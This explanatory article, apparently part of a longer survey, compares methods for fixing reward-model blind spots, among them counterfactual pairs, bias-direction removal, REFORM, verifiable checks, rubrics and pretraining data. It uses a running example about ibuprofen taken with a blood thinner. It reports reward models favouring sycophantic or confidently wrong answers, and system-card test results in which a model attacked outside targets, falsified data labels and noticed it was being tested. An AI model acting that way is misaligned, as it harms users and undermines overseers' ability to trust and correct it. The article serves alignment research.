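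1. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature.
3. They added a new pair, with the original chosen answer still preferred to the rewritten one.
4. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons and fine-tuned the reward model on them.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and the reward model gives 1.5 points for jargon. Adding jargon to the rejected answer cuts the gap to 0.5, which raises the loss on the pair from 0.13 to 0.47. The reward model can lower that loss by giving fewer points for jargon.

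Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models already chose the more agreeable answer less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction. The design makes this likely because it adds the feature only to rejected answers, so a reward model can learn to penalize agreement instead of ignoring it.

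The outside information here is the researchers' judgement that a feature shouldn't raise the score. The new pairs reuse the old labels, so if raters wrongly preferred "yes, that's fine" to the warning, the new pair contains the same mistake.

A variant that asks raters again could do more. Suppose developers rewrite the warning to be as friendly as the "yes", so that raters who don't know the risk split evenly between the two. If 10% of raters know the risk and always choose the warning, the warning wins 55% of comparisons, up from 46% before the rewrite. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the warning against the "yes" by about 7, whereas before the rewrite it multiplied the odds of the "yes" by 5. Because the other raters split evenly, the few informed raters decide the outcome. If no rater knows the risk, the vote is 50–50 and training doesn't change the odds.

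A language model can write counterfactual pairs in bulk, but someone has to suspect a cue before the model can write pairs to test it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only five cues, in single-turn English conversations.

### Removing a bias direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues remove a known bias without retraining the reward model. The method finds the direction in the model's internal state h that corresponds to the bias, and deletes it before the weights w turn h into a score:

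1. Collect pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, such as "The answer is 12" with and without an expression of doubt.
2. Average the internal states of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
3. For each new answer, replace h with h − α(p · h)p, where α = 1 removes the direction completely.
4. Compute the score from the new state.

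Removing the direction lowers the score by α(p · h)(w · p), where p · h is the answer's value along the direction and w · p is the number of points the weights give each unit. With α = 1, an answer with a value of 3 loses 1.5 points if each unit is worth 0.5. The researcher supplies only examples of a feature that shouldn't affect the score.

This method reduced length bias in both directions. An older reward model preferred long answers, while several recent ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. In best-of-64 selection on new grade-school math problems, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

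The results for expressed uncertainty are more relevant to safety. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included hesitant wording, and they scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. After the correction, each model scored confident wording higher on questions it ranked correctly and hesitant wording higher on questions it got wrong. The models therefore already contained some information about their own reliability, which a general bias toward confidence had masked.

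The strength of the correction, α, needs tuning. In a separate test with stated confidence levels, α = 1 raised the correlation between one model's preferred confidence level and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. For two other models, even α = 1 made the result worse.

The method failed for sycophancy. The table shows how often each reward model favored the answer that a user suggested, on questions it ranked correctly without a suggestion:

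| Reward model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Favors the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't lower the first figure without lowering the second or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction overlaps with useful information. For example, if the directions for "agrees with the user" and "is correct" have a cosine of 0.8, removing the agreement direction shortens the correctness direction by 40%.

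A judge that commits to its own answer before seeing the user's suggestion may suit this problem better, and so may a penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false. Corrections of this kind can't add a fact that the network doesn't represent.

### Searching for the reward model's failures

Bias corrections need a list of suspected cues. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, by Pathmanathan and Huang, proposes REFORM, a method that works without one. REFORM searches for good answers that score low and bad answers that score high, using the reward model's own scores to guide the writing of new answers and a language model to keep the text fluent. Each failure becomes a new training pair with the order corrected, and a new reward model trains on the old and new pairs together.

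Pathmanathan and Huang searched only around the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these influence training most. They tested the result on altered answers, such as those with padding or misspelled words. REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, though it did slightly worse on changes in capitalisation. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test examples each, these drops are about three and nine answers, so they may be due to chance.

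The search can find answers that the reward model overrates, such as the table of invented "safe" doses, before reinforcement learning does. Ordinary sampling from the policy would seldom produce these answers.

REFORM adds very little outside knowledge, though, because people labelled none of the new answers. It assumes that a variant of a good answer is still good, and relies on models trained on the same preference data to keep the variant good. If that data favors "yes, that's fine", REFORM will treat new versions of this answer as good and teach the reward model to score them higher. The search also starts from the pairs with the lowest loss, where the reward model is already most confident, so it starts far from any harm that the data omits. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that people could label the new answers in a further round. That would add outside knowledge but take up the raters'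 time.

### Checks against the world

A program that runs code or a proof checker that verifies each step doesn't depend on what either model has learned. The policy writes an answer, the program or checker accepts or rejects it, and the result becomes the reward.

A check corrects only the errors it can detect. Suppose 20% of a policy's programs are correct, and all of these pass a small set of tests, but so do 30% of the faulty ones. If training removes every program that fails, only about 45% of the remaining programs are correct. Further training against the same tests won't raise that share, and may lower it if the policy learns to write faulty programs that pass. A proof checker doesn't accept faulty proofs, but someone still has to state the right theorem.

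For the ibuprofen question, developers could check answers against a drug-interaction database. They would look up the two drugs, extract what the answer claims about them, and lower the reward if the answer contradicts the entry or leaves out a serious warning. The knowledge comes from the pharmacologists who compiled the database. A language model would probably do the extraction and could misread an answer, but it wouldn't need to know about the risk in advance. The check fails if the user doesn't name both drugs or if the database has no entry for the combination.

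Some harms appear only later. Jafari and colleagues note that the consequences of mental health advice can take months or years to unfold, so a rater can't see them. Training on such outcomes would add information that no document contains, but it would require a lot of data. Suppose one in 1,000 users has a serious bleed after a good answer and three in 1,000 after a bad one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, developers would have to follow up about 7,800 users for each answer. They also can't ethically give people advice they suspect is dangerous, so they would have to learn from past mistakes, without a controlled comparison.

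Checks are strongest where the answer is a number or a program. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests use tasks with verifiable answers, and that many important open-ended tasks are hard to verify.

### Rules, rubrics and critiques

Experts can pass on their knowledge through written instructions instead of reading every answer. A model compares each answer with the instructions and either scores it or writes a critique that the policy uses to revise it. How much knowledge this adds depends on how specific the instructions are.

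A general rule such as "do not give dangerous medical advice" helps only if the model applying it can recognise the danger. If the grader lacks the knowledge to do so, its critiques will lack it too.

A rubric for this particular question can supply the missing fact. Suppose a pharmacist awards 10 points for a warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting that the user ask about other painkillers and 2 for a friendly tone, and subtracts 10 for saying that the combination is safe. The final score is the total divided by 15, with negative totals counted as zero:

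| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly "yes, that's fine" | 2 − 10 | 0 |
| Blunt "no, this can cause serious bleeding" | 10 | 0.67 |
| Friendly warning that suggests asking about other painkillers | 15 | 1 |

The grader now only has to check whether the answer mentions bleeding, which requires reading ability but no knowledge of pharmacology. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.67 multiplies the odds of the blunt warning over the friendly "yes" by almost 800.

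HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, uses rubrics of this type. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and a grader based on GPT-4.1 applies them. For *HealthBench Professional*, which tests models on clinicians' own tasks, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. This takes a lot of work for each conversation, and a rubric written for ibuprofen can't be reused for another drug.

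Graders also have biases. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Grading against narrow criteria leaves less room for this bias than grading on an overall impression.

Developers also write rules about how to respond when the user's intention is unclear. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes "safe-completions", a training method that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's apparent intent, and teaches the model to be as helpful as a safety policy allows. OpenAI found that this improved safety, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The method depends on a policy that covers the harm and a grader that can recognise it.

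Rules can also help when the model reads them directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model had to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a clearer prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. In another simulated test, by Apollo Research, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm of inaccurate data. The model often suspected it was being tested, so these rates may not hold in real use, but they suggest that some bad behaviour persists because nobody has stated the limit or the harm.

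A rule that rewards admitting ignorance can reduce even harms that its writers didn't foresee. A model that has never learned about blood thinners can still say it isn't sure and suggest asking a pharmacist. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, from OpenAI, describes mixing a small amount of training data on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into ordinary training. The model also improved in areas outside that data, including harmful advice and mental health. According to gentic.news, it improved on 44 of 53 safety benchmarks, and training on health data alone reduced reward hacking in unrelated tasks.

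Unlike medical facts, such traits can transfer to new subjects. But a model that is confident the combination is safe will still call it safe, because it has no uncertainty to admit. A reward model that penalises expressions of doubt, like those Fein and colleagues tested, would also work against this training.

### Changing the pretraining data

Developers usually build both the reference policy and the reward model from pretrained language models, so pretraining data affect both. Christian and colleagues cite the values that reward models inherit as a reason to do safety work during pretraining.

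If developers train the base model on many additional documents that explain the danger of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the model assigns that warning a higher probability. It may also learn to represent safe and unsafe drug combinations differently. A reward model built from it can then give those combinations different scores without changing the layers below its scoring layer, and it may need only a few comparisons about drug safety to apply the distinction to drugs that no comparison mentions.

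New documents don't correct bad comparisons, however. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give the friendly "yes" and the warning, and uninformed raters choose the "yes" 60% of the time. After training at β = 0.1, the "yes" is 58 times as common as the warning. If better pretraining data first make the warning four times as likely relative to the "yes", the "yes" is still 14 times as common after training, provided the reward model fits the same comparisons. Pretraining data therefore help most when the comparisons don't cover a harm and the reward model has to generalise.

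This is also the most expensive method to revise, since any change means training a new base model and repeating every later stage. Removing dangerous text may also leave the model unable to recognise the harms that text described. Developers also can't add documents about a harm that no one has described.

There is little direct evidence. OpenAI says it improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. That result reflects all the changes together, so we can't tell how much the pretraining data contributed. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. Among tasks where neither model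 showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

### How developers combined these methods in 2025 and 2026

Developers combine several sources of supervision. In May 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. In October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

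According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians now review sample answers, describe ideal behaviour and identify ways the model fails. Identifying failures may be the most valuable of these tasks for addressing harms that both models miss, because a physician can report a harm that nobody has listed yet.

Anthropic trains its models toward the values in a written constitution and pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* reports that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, and that child safety needed improvement in some areas. Anthropic largely fixed these problems by changing the instructions that its app gives the model before each conversation, and planned to address them in training for later releases. Such instructions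 are quick to change, but they leave the model's underlying tendencies in place and don't protect people who use the model without them.

OpenAI added stricter rules for users under 18 in the later stages of training GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model did better than its predecessor in all six areas tested, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, which can reveal failures that the training missed.

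Nearly all of these measures address harms that someone had already noticed. Broad traits, monitoring, and physicians who look for new kinds of failure might help with harms that no one had noticed.

### Which failures each method can address

Four of the eight combinations of likelihood, score and truth are failures, and each has a column below labeled with its ibuprofen example. The correct warning in pharmacological shorthand needs a higher score, but it must also appear in training, so either the policy must sample it or someone must write it.

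| Method | Friendly "yes" (harmful) | Curt "no" (acceptable) | Invented doses (harmful) | Warning in shorthand (acceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels and targeted prompts | Yes, if the experts know the risk | Yes | Only if experts see such an answer | Yes, if an expert writes it |
| Counterfactual pairs | Only if the original labels are right | Yes, if curtness is the false cue | Partly, if confident wording is the cue | No; pairs against jargon lower its score |
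| Removing a bias direction | Not if the cause is agreement with the user | Yes, if the model penalises short answers | Partly, if confident wording is the cue | Little effect |
| Searching for reward-model failures | No, unless informed people label the results | Yes, for variants of answers known to be good | Yes; this is its main use | Only if the search finds it |
| Checks against the world | Yes, if the check covers the interaction | Yes | Yes, once the answer appears | Yes, once the answer appears |
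| Specific rubrics | Yes, even if the grader doesn't know the risk | Yes | Yes, if a criterion covers doses | Yes, once the answer appears |
| General rules and critiques | Only if the grader knows the risk | Yes, if the grader knows the risk | Only if the grader can tell that the doses are wrong | Only if the grader understands it |
| Pretraining data | Yes, unless the comparisons still favor it | Partly, through better generalisation | Partly, through better generalisation | Partly, by making correct warnings more likely |
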